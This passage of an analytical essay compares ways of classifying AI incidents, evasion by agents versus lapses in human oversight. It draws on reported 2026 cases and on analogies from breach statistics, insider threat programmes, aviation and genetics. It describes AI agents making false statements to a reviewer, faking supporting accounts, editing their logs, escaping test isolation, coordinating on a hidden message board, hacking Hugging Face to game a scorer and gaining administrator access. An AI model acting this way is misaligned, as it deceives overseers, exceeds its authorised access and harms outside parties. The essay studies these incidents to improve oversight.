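It is unclear whether the agent meant to deceive real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged it "more likely" that the website was real, but the agent then seems to have decided that the developers were part of the test. Someone classifying the incident could record "yes" for making false statements to get past a reviewer and "unknown" for knowingly deceiving a real person. The agents never tried to break out of AISI's sandbox, and the reviewer they worked against was from outside AISI.

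### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report trace the problem to training runs in May.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
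| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Left each other messages on an internal software server and reached the internet through it | An OpenAI team saw signs of both, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | Responders traced an alert to the ExploitGym tests and the message board; on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
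| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Built a new message board and regained internet access | OpenAI had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning in these tests |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 16–17 July | Were still targeting OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
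| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI responded to an alert, stopped the tests, linked them to the break-in and disclosed this |

Hugging Face had found the intrusion before OpenAI did, largely by using AI of its own, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents wrote between 7 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had got those answers. OpenAI says its version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

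The agents had clearly bypassed the controls meant to separate them from each other and from the internet. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to join it. But Wijk and colleagues found that when agents discussed falsifying their own records, the aim was always to fool the scorer, not a person. An investigator who recorded only that deception occurred would miss that difference.

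The two missed warnings, in May and June, were lapses by OpenAI. So was the lack of monitoring, since the company already used such monitors on most of its internal coding agents. It had also set tasks that might have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. It is hard to judge from outside how far the instructions contributed, because OpenAI hasn't published the prompt it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

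Afterwards, OpenAI changed both its supervision and its training. It isolated tests more strictly and required monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. When a severe alert comes in, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also locked away the unreleased model and is training other models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

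### What each approach would lead them to fix

The table shows what AISI and OpenAI would probably fix if they relied only on how each approach recorded their incident.

| Approach | AISI | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One category | Internet access and live monitoring | Isolation of tests and live monitoring |
| Two categories, filed as evasion | Stop using Mythos 5 in such tests, or ask Anthropic to retrain it | Retrain or withdraw the model |
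| Two categories, filed as a lapse | Prompts and live monitoring | Monitoring, handling of warnings and authority to stop a run |
| Several attributes | All of these, and the decision to allow open internet access | All of these, and the use of tasks that no model had solved |

A single category works fairly well for incidents that involve both evasion and oversight failures. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complains that people have lumped together incidents with different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, whereas AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. But he adds that the common failure was the lack of monitoring, and someone who classified the two incidents together would probably notice that first.

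Separate categories work badly if each incident can have only one label. If OpenAI had labelled its incident only as evasion, it might have retrained the model without asking why staff let the run continue in June. Labelling it only as an oversight failure might have led OpenAI to improve its monitoring but keep a model that had learned in training to probe the systems around it. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and now brings several specialist teams into the response.

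Experts can also label the same events differently. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, stresses that agents from several developers repeatedly took routes that nobody had authorised. A coder limited to one label would have to side with one of them, although both descriptions are accurate.

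Splitters could avoid this by allowing both labels, which is a small version of attribute coding, but AISI's and OpenAI's incidents would then get the same code. A third field recording whether anyone had seen a warning beforehand would separate them, because only OpenAI is known to have had a warning.

Serious incidents probably involve both evasion and oversight failure more often than minor ones do, because an evasion that competent supervisors catch early rarely becomes serious. Two cases are too few to estimate how much more often, particularly as both happened in tests with some safeguards deliberately switched off.

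### IST's warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, grades incidents by how alarming they are. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five warning levels above normal operation, which is Level 0:

- Level 1: warning signs appear only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: isolated incidents occur in real-world use, or several research findings point to the same warning sign.
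- Level 3: several real-world incidents show a consistent pattern.
- Level 4: incidents are widespread, with three or more warning signs in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm.
- Level 5: control has fundamentally broken down, and attempts to correct it don't work.

IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places the AISI and OpenAI incidents at Level 2, along with three that Anthropic reported. All of these incidents reached real systems, and in each one agents acquired resources without authorisation.

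That rating could be too low for the AISI incident. IST finds three warning signs in it (unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception, and manipulation), and the agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Both features are on the list of conditions for Level 4, but IST doesn't explain whether a case must meet all of them. If it must, Level 4 is too high, because the incidents weren't widespread and AISI found no harm.

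All seven of IST's warning signs describe the AI system's behaviour, so an oversight lapse can't raise the level by itself. But IST also found that the incidents shared three conditions that people had created or allowed: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. The scale may help a government decide how worried to be, but an organisation that recorded only "Level 2" would have no record of the conditions it needs to fix.

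### How one failure leads to the other

A lapse in oversight can give an AI system a chance to evade it. OpenAI's staff had found the message board by 27 June, but the run continued. The company later closed the route the agents had been using, but its leaders did not understand that the agents were cooperating, and the agents rebuilt the board within days. If OpenAI records only the July break-in, the record will leave out the company's earlier chances to prevent it.

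Evasion can also make a careful person look careless. Suppose the maintainer in the AISI incident had accepted the malicious code. The project's public history would have shown a clear warning followed by an approval, and most readers would have blamed the maintainer. Only readers who knew that one agent controlled both supportive accounts would have seen that the maintainer had received a fake second opinion.

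Reviewers who rely on an agent's records face the same danger. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all of them minor, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its own graders and monitors use. If an agent did falsify those logs, a reviewer who approved its work might seem to have overlooked something the logs never showed. Incident records would then count some evasions as oversight failures.

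People can become less vigilant when a system has been reliable for a long time. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable. It had also been unclear whether models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to deceive people online. IST reports that earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle in their sandbox and given up. This may have made the sandbox look more secure than it was, since a more persistent model could get through it.

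This kind of misplaced trust is an ordinary oversight failure if the earlier models were simply well behaved or not very capable. If a system behaved well to earn trust that it could abuse later, the misplaced trust would be partly due to evasion. Neither AISI nor OpenAI reports any sign of that.

### Removing one cause at a time

Investigators could try to separate the causes by asking whether the harm would have occurred with a model that didn't seek to evade control, and whether it would have occurred with competent oversight. The three versions of the payments company's incident produce three different pairs of answers, and the OpenAI incident produces a fourth.

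| Harm without evasion? | Harm with competent oversight? | What the rule implies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | The lapse was necessary | Plain-view deletion |
| No | Yes | The evasion was necessary | Disguised deletion, with a careful reviewer |
| No | No | Both were necessary | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face |
| Yes | Yes | Neither was necessary | Disguised deletion that the reviewer approved unread |

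In the last row, the description was false and the reviewer wasn't reading it. Fixing only one of these problems wouldn't have helped, so the rule clears both the agent and the reviewer, although the company needs to deal with both.

AISI's tests allow a rough check of the first question. Mythos 5 agents overstepped in nine of their 43 runs. Agents using the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't overstep in any of their 44 combined runs, which also lacked purpose-built monitoring. At Mythos 5's rate, they would have overstepped in about nine. Poor supervision therefore wasn't enough by itself to produce the behaviour, although the other models might have been less capable or received fewer of the faulty prompts. AISI thinks live monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, so better oversight would probably have prevented at least the later actions.

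OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. An alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June staff had investigated an alert and let the run continue. With the new rule about pausing within 30 minutes, competent oversight would probably have prevented the harm.

Anthropic's incidents would be classified differently. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the earliest activity dated from April and that two of the organisations hadn't noticed it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration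 in an outside partner's test environment. IST adds that the models' prompts described the environment as simulated and offline.

A model that wasn't trying to evade anyone could easily have made the same mistake, so the rule suggests a lapse. But one model had reasoned that its next step would be a real attack if the internet was real, then decided that the environment was staged. A more cautious model would have stopped at that point. The rule has no category for a model that uses poor judgement without being evasive.

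The answers also depend on what counts as competent, so investigators need to state their standard before they answer. AISI says that its choices about internet access and filters were common practice, and Hobbhahn calls the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", although he thinks purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. AISI's decision to allow internet access was competent by the standard of common practice, but not by the standard of what AISI does now. Similarly, in the disguised deletion, the reviewer was competent but the approval screen was inadequate because it hid the script.

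The two questions aren't fully independent. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's public products. So whether a model evades control depends partly on choices people make.

### Why shares of blame don't add up

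When both causes are necessary, removing either one prevents all the harm. Each is then responsible for 100% of it, and the total is 200%. The difficulty remains when the causes only raise the risk. Suppose the chance of a serious incident in a year is:

- 0% with an honest agent and good oversight;
- 1% with an honest agent and poor oversight;
- 2% with an evasive agent and good oversight;
- 20% with an evasive agent and poor oversight.

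A company with both problems has a 20% risk. It could cut that to 1% by replacing the agent, or to 2% by improving its oversight. These cuts are 95% and 90% of the original risk, which add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of one total. Of the 20 percentage points, 17 arise only when the two problems occur together (20 − 1 − 2), and the figures give no basis for assigning those points to either problem.

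One convention for dividing the points between the two causes is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each cause adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Here it would give evasion 10.5 points and poor oversight 9.5. But whenever both causes are strictly necessary, it splits the points evenly, whether the supervisors ignored one warning or fifty. The company would learn more from the figures of 19 and 18, which measure what each repair would achieve.

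### Naming a primary cause

Some people still need to assign each mixed incident to one category. A court has to decide who pays, and a statistician who counts mixed incidents under both categories will record more causes than incidents. Martin thinks clearer civil liability might help with failures in testing, and that people must be accountable for what agents do because "they're created by humans and they're tasked by humans".

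That argument is persuasive about responsibility, but it doesn't require anyone to choose between evasion and a lapse. An AI system can't pay damages, so courts choose between people and organisations. OpenAI had trained and tested the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so it would be the obvious defendant under either label. If AISI's tests had done harm, a court might have had to choose between Anthropic, which trained Mythos 5, and AISI, which ran it with the filters off. Courts can also divide damages by percentage, but they do so largely by judging how badly each party behaved.

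The case for choosing a primary cause is stronger for statistics. Death certificates can list several conditions, and statisticians use fixed rules to select one underlying cause, broadly the one that started the chain of events. An incident database could do the same and keep its other fields, but its results would depend heavily on the rule. If coders chose the earliest cause of the Hugging Face incident, they might pick the flawed training that rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and count the incident as a lapse by OpenAI. If they chose the last cause, they would pick the break-in and count it as an evasion. Two databases with identical incidents could have opposite totals, so each would need to include its rule with its figures.

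## What security and aviation learned from the same choice

The American telecoms company Verizon studies each year how organisations lose data. Its *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) gives one of the main figures under both an old counting rule and a new one. The old figure combined employees who abused their access with employees who made honest mistakes. Aviation regulators and geneticists faced similar choices long enough ago that some of the results are now visible.

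### Recording several actions in one breach

Verizon could recalculate the figure because of the way it records breaches. Its scheme, VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing), has separate fields for who acted, what they did, which assets they affected and what happened to those assets. VERIS's *Threat Actions* sets out seven kinds of action: malware, hacking, social (such as deceiving an employee), misuse, physical, error and environmental. Three of them are the most relevant to evasion and lapses:

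- Hacking is deliberately getting round technical protections to reach or harm data without authorisation.
- Misuse is using access that an organisation has granted in a way it didn't intend, with or without malice.
- Error is inadvertently doing something wrong or leaving it undone.

VERIS coders answer a separate yes-or-no question about each kind. If an administrator accidentally leaves a server unprotected and a criminal breaks in, coders can answer yes to both error and hacking. Under VERIS, the administrator wouldn't be a "threat actor" in that breach, but an employee who let the criminal in by violating company policy would be.

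The shares can therefore add up to more than 100%. Verizon's *Appendices* (2024) give the example of five breaches that each involved phishing, malware and stolen passwords. Verizon does not divide each breach among its causes, so it counts five social actions, five malware actions and five hacking actions, or 300% in total.

VERIS would probably classify both of the payments company's deletions as misuse. The disguised deletion qualifies because the agent used access the company had given it in a way nobody intended. The plain-view deletion probably qualifies too, because the reviewer knowingly skipped a check that company rules required, and VERIS's error category excludes anything people leave undone on purpose. A coder would need the separate motive field to tell the two apart. That field works well for people, but it is much less clear what a coder should enter for an AI agent. In VERIS's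 *Topic Specific Guidance*, for example, a person's lost laptop is an error due to carelessness, with no motive.

Elsewhere, VERIS splits by intent. Its physical category includes theft and sabotage but leaves out floods and power cuts, partly so that each category matches the controls that address it. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, goes further and omits honest mistakes. When the Center for Threat-Informed Defense mapped the catalogue to VERIS, it found no techniques that matched the error category. A security team that planned only from ATT&CK would be well prepared for attackers but might overlook the unprotected server.

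VERIS has two weaknesses that would matter more for AI. One is that it doesn't record the order of events, though Verizon was considering adding this when it released version 1.3.2. The other is that Verizon treats "unknown" as unmeasured and leaves those cases out when it calculates a share. Suppose investigators found evasion in 10 of 100 AI incidents, ruled it out in 30 and couldn't tell in the other 60. Verizon's method would give a share of 25%, but the true share could be anything from 10% to 70%.

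### Taking malice out of the "human element"

Verizon's "human element" is the share of breaches in which people's behaviour played a part. Companies often quote it to justify spending on security training. Until 2024, it included malicious insiders, employees who deliberately abuse their access. Verizon removed them because teaching people to spot scams won't stop someone who wants to steal data. Among the 10,626 breaches in that year's report, the human element was 68% without malicious insiders and 76% with them.

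Under the old rule, the figure had risen slightly from the 74% Verizon reported the year before. But a manager who compared only the headline figures, 74% and then 68%, might have concluded that their company's training was working. Verizon avoided this confusion by printing the figure under both rules and redrawing its chart of earlier years without malicious insiders. It could do that only because it had recorded misuse separately all along.

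Verizon has kept the new rule. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) calls the figure the "non-intentional human element" and puts it at 62%, up from 60%. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) also lists errors and privilege misuse as separate patterns, at 8% and 3% of breaches. Two years earlier, they were 25% and 8%.

Verizon's sources change from year to year, so those falls don't show that employees have become more careful or more honest. For the 2026 edition, Verizon collected much more data on ransomware and large extortion campaigns, which lowers the share of everything else. In 2024, errors rose after it gained data from several bodies that collect mandatory breach reports. Verizon took this as support for its suspicion that errors are more common than news coverage suggests. AI incident databases rely heavily on news coverage and volunteers,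 so mandatory reporting might also reveal many more oversight lapses.

The human element still mixes mistakes with deception. DomainTools (2025) reproduces Verizon's 2025 breakdown, in which some categories overlap: abuse of passwords and other credentials (32%), social actions such as phishing (23%), errors (14%) and interaction with malware (7%). A reviewer who believed a false description and one who misread a true one would both be counted. That is reasonable for deciding how much training people need, since training might help both reviewers. But a company deciding whether to keep its agent most needs to know whether the agent's description was false, and the figure would hide that.

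In its 2026 report, Verizon also again distinguished between two kinds of deception, phishing and pretexting. Phishing is usually a message that the victim reads later, while pretexting involves a live exchange with someone who has invented a story. Verizon separates them because they call for different countermeasures. Employees can learn to check who sent an email, but a help desk needs firm rules about what its staff may do for a persuasive caller. Adding pretexting to the list of ways breaches begin also lowered the share attributed to stolen credentials. That share fell from 22% to 13%, but it would have fallen only to 16% without the new entry.

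The comparison with AI is weakest on training. Verizon treats the idea of awareness training for malicious insiders as a joke, but AI developers do train models not to deceive people. Retraining might therefore fix both evasive and confused agents. The payments company would still need to know whether to have the model retrained or to train its staff.

### Insiders who mean harm and insiders who don't

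The US government put deliberate and accidental insider threats under one definition. Its National Insider Threat Policy of 2012 covers the threat that people will use their authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the country's security. The policy followed an army analyst's deliberate leak of hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks, but an official who loses a laptop holding classified files can also do serious damage.

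Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme spent more than a decade studying insiders who committed fraud, theft and sabotage before it published a separate study of unintentional insider threats in 2013. Motives such as money and revenge can't explain why somebody emails a file to the wrong person, so CERT looked at causes such as fatigue, workload and poor judgement of risk. Its recommendations included more usable security tools and less stressful working conditions. In 2017, after studying the causes separately, CERT widened its general definition of insider threat to cover both deliberate and unintentional threats.

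A joint programme makes the most sense for detection. Software that stops confidential files from leaving the company works against both thieves and careless employees. Verizon's 2026 report found that the use of unauthorised AI services had become the third most common non-malicious insider action that such software detected. After detection, the company has to treat the two groups differently. It might dismiss a thief but would probably retrain a careless employee.

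Joint programmes could also discourage people from admitting mistakes. Even in exercises, only 11% of people who clicked on a fake phishing email in 2023 reported it. Many may not have noticed their mistake, but employees are unlikely to report more if the people they report to spend most of their time looking for spies. There seems to be no published comparison of joint and separate programmes, so the fact that governments and companies use joint ones is weak evidence that they work.

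An AI agent resembles an insider more than a hacker, because the company has given it access and expects it to use that access. But intent is hard to establish. *incident-subtype-vocab*, a list of codes from CMU SEI, which houses CERT, defines one kind of insider fraud as "knowingly and willfully" making false statements or concealing information. When the suspect is a person, investigators can look for debts or a grudge, interview colleagues and ask for an explanation. An agent has no debts, and its explanation may depend on how somebody words the question. However, investigators can run the same agent hundreds of times and change one detail each time, which they can't do with an employee.

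### A cockpit door with the danger inside

Reinforced cockpit doors show how a safeguard against one threat can make another worse. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, regulators required doors that could resist gunfire and forced entry. An American team of airline, pilot and aircraft-design representatives judged the added safety risks small compared with the danger of intruders. The French air accident authority's final report, *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (BEA, 2016), explains how a reinforced door kept a crew from saving their aircraft.

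The aircraft was a Germanwings Airbus A320. Cabin crew could ask to enter the cockpit by typing a code on a keypad. If they thought the pilots had collapsed, they could type an emergency code that unlocked the door after 15 seconds unless somebody inside responded. A pilot could refuse by moving a switch to "lock", which also disabled the keypad for five minutes. The system could therefore deal with an intruder outside or an unconscious pilot inside, but not with a pilot who wanted to keep the crew out.

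During a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, the captain left the cockpit. About 30 seconds later, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. He kept the door locked and ignored calls from the crew and air traffic controllers. Roughly ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

The co-pilot couldn't testify, so the BEA had to infer his intention largely from his actions. During the descent he changed the selected speed several times, which an unconscious pilot couldn't have done. On the outbound flight that morning, while the captain was out of the cockpit, he had also repeatedly selected an altitude of 100 feet. He selected a normal altitude two seconds before the buzzer sounded to request entry to the cockpit. Investigators can look for the same pattern in an AI agent. The aircraft had been transmitting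 these settings, but French controllers' screens didn't yet display them, much as the payments company's approval screen left out the script.

BEA also had medical records, which have no close equivalent for a model. The co-pilot had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, and a doctor had recommended hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. Aviation authorities relied on pilots to report their own illnesses. BEA thought the co-pilot had probably feared losing his right to fly. It also pointed to his lack of insurance against lost income and to unclear German rules on when doctors may break confidentiality. A deliberate act had got past weak supervision, and most of BEA's 11 recommendations were about repairing that supervision.

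BEA did not recommend changing the cockpit door, writing that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." It considered fingerprint locks, a key for the pilot who leaves, and moving the door so that the toilet would be on the cockpit side. It judged that each would weaken security or add cost for little or no security benefit. It also still considered attacks from the cabin the greater danger. A locked door can also help when a pilot is the problem. In 2012, a JetBlue captain who had become incoherent left the cockpit and tried to use his code to get back in. Passengers restrained him outside while the first officer and an off-duty captain landed the aircraft.

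Regulators have changed their minds twice about whether a pilot may be alone in the cockpit. Three days after the Germanwings crash, EASA (2015), the EU's aviation safety agency, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people there at all times or take an equivalent measure. A flight attendant could be the second person when a pilot left, and could open the door in an emergency. BEA thought a second person would make a deliberate crash harder but not impossible. In Morocco in 1994, a captain had deliberately crashed an aircraft with his co-pilot beside him.

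Many in the industry disliked the rule. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) covers more than 3,700 answers, 86% of them from individual pilots. To keep the pilots from dominating, EASA analysed a weighted group of 268. Of these, 165 didn't think the measures were effective and appropriate, and 81 did. Among people who saw new risks in the rule, the most common concern was security, because the rule brought another person into the cockpit. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that in July 2016 EASA began letting airlines decide for themselves whether to follow the rule, after assessing the risks.

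The two-person rule returned ten years later with a different main aim, to protect against a pilot becoming incapacitated while alone in the cockpit. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommends two people, though this isn't mandatory and airlines can use other measures if they show that these are equally safe. In 2024, a Lufthansa co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit, and the aircraft flew on autopilot for about ten minutes with nobody in control. EASA says experience in countries that require two people, such as the United States and China, shows that the policy works when airlines train the crew for it.

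So a measure that EASA introduced because of a deliberate act may be more useful against illness, which supports the lumpers' view that some safeguards are worth having whatever the cause. But EASA had to consider the causes separately to see this, because a flight attendant who can open the door for the captain solves most of the problem when a pilot has fainted, and perhaps much less of it when a pilot is determined to crash.

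The payments company could repeat the airlines' mistake with the cockpit door. Suppose it gives the database passwords only to the agent, so that staff can't delete records by accident. If the agent then works against the company, nobody can get into the database to stop it. The company can solve this more easily than the airlines can, by keeping a spare set of passwords where the agent can't reach them, although an attacker might steal those.

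The two-person rule works less well for AI. A flight attendant is unlikely to share a pilot's wish to crash, but a second copy of the same AI model may well share the first one's tendency to evade control. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, although some refused. If the company wants one agent to watch another, it should at least use a different model for the watcher.

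### A disease that doctors split by its cause

Doctors have long split diseases by cause and looked at whether patients benefit. The Johns Hopkins geneticist Victor McKusick gave reasons for both lumping and splitting in a 1969 essay, *On Lumpers and Splitters, or the Nosology of Genetic Disease* (nosology is the classification of diseases). One faulty gene can cause problems in several parts of the body, so doctors should lump together signs that look unrelated. Faults in different genes can also produce almost the same illness, so doctors should sometimes split what looks like one disease.

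Marfan syndrome is a good example of both. People who have it tend to be tall with long limbs, and they may have dislocated lenses and a weak aorta, the body's main artery. These signs all come from a single inherited fault in connective tissue, so it makes sense to lump them together. But some people diagnosed with Marfan syndrome turned out to have another disease, homocystinuria, first described in 1962. Their bodies can't properly break down homocysteine, a product of one of the amino acids in food. They too are often tall with dislocated lenses, but their greatest danger is blood clots.

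Separating homocystinuria from Marfan syndrome changed the treatment. Many people with homocystinuria improve on high doses of vitamin B6, and others need a diet low in the amino acid methionine. Neither treatment corrects the fault in Marfan syndrome, for which doctors monitor the aorta and give drugs to reduce the strain on it. In 2001, Sufin Yap and colleagues reported 17 clots and other vascular events among 158 treated patients with homocystinuria, compared with about 112 expected without treatment. The expected number came from earlier patients rather than a randomised trial, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

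McKusick's two reasons apply fairly well to AI. An agent that writes false descriptions, gives itself extra permissions and edits its logs may do all three because of one underlying tendency. Classifying by cause would group these behaviors even though they look different, and it would separate the payments company's two deletions.

The comparison is weaker on diagnosis. Doctors could identify homocystinuria with a chemical test of the patient's urine, and testing didn't change how the faulty enzyme worked. An AI model might behave better when it is tested. Nobody has an equally dependable test for evasion, so separate labels for AI incidents will be less reliable than separate diagnoses were for these patients.

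Doctors also divided homocystinuria again by giving patients vitamin B6 and seeing who responded. The payments company could try the same approach by showing reviewers the full script for every request. If the bad deletions stop, the old screen was probably a large part of the problem, whether or not the agent had been exploiting it.
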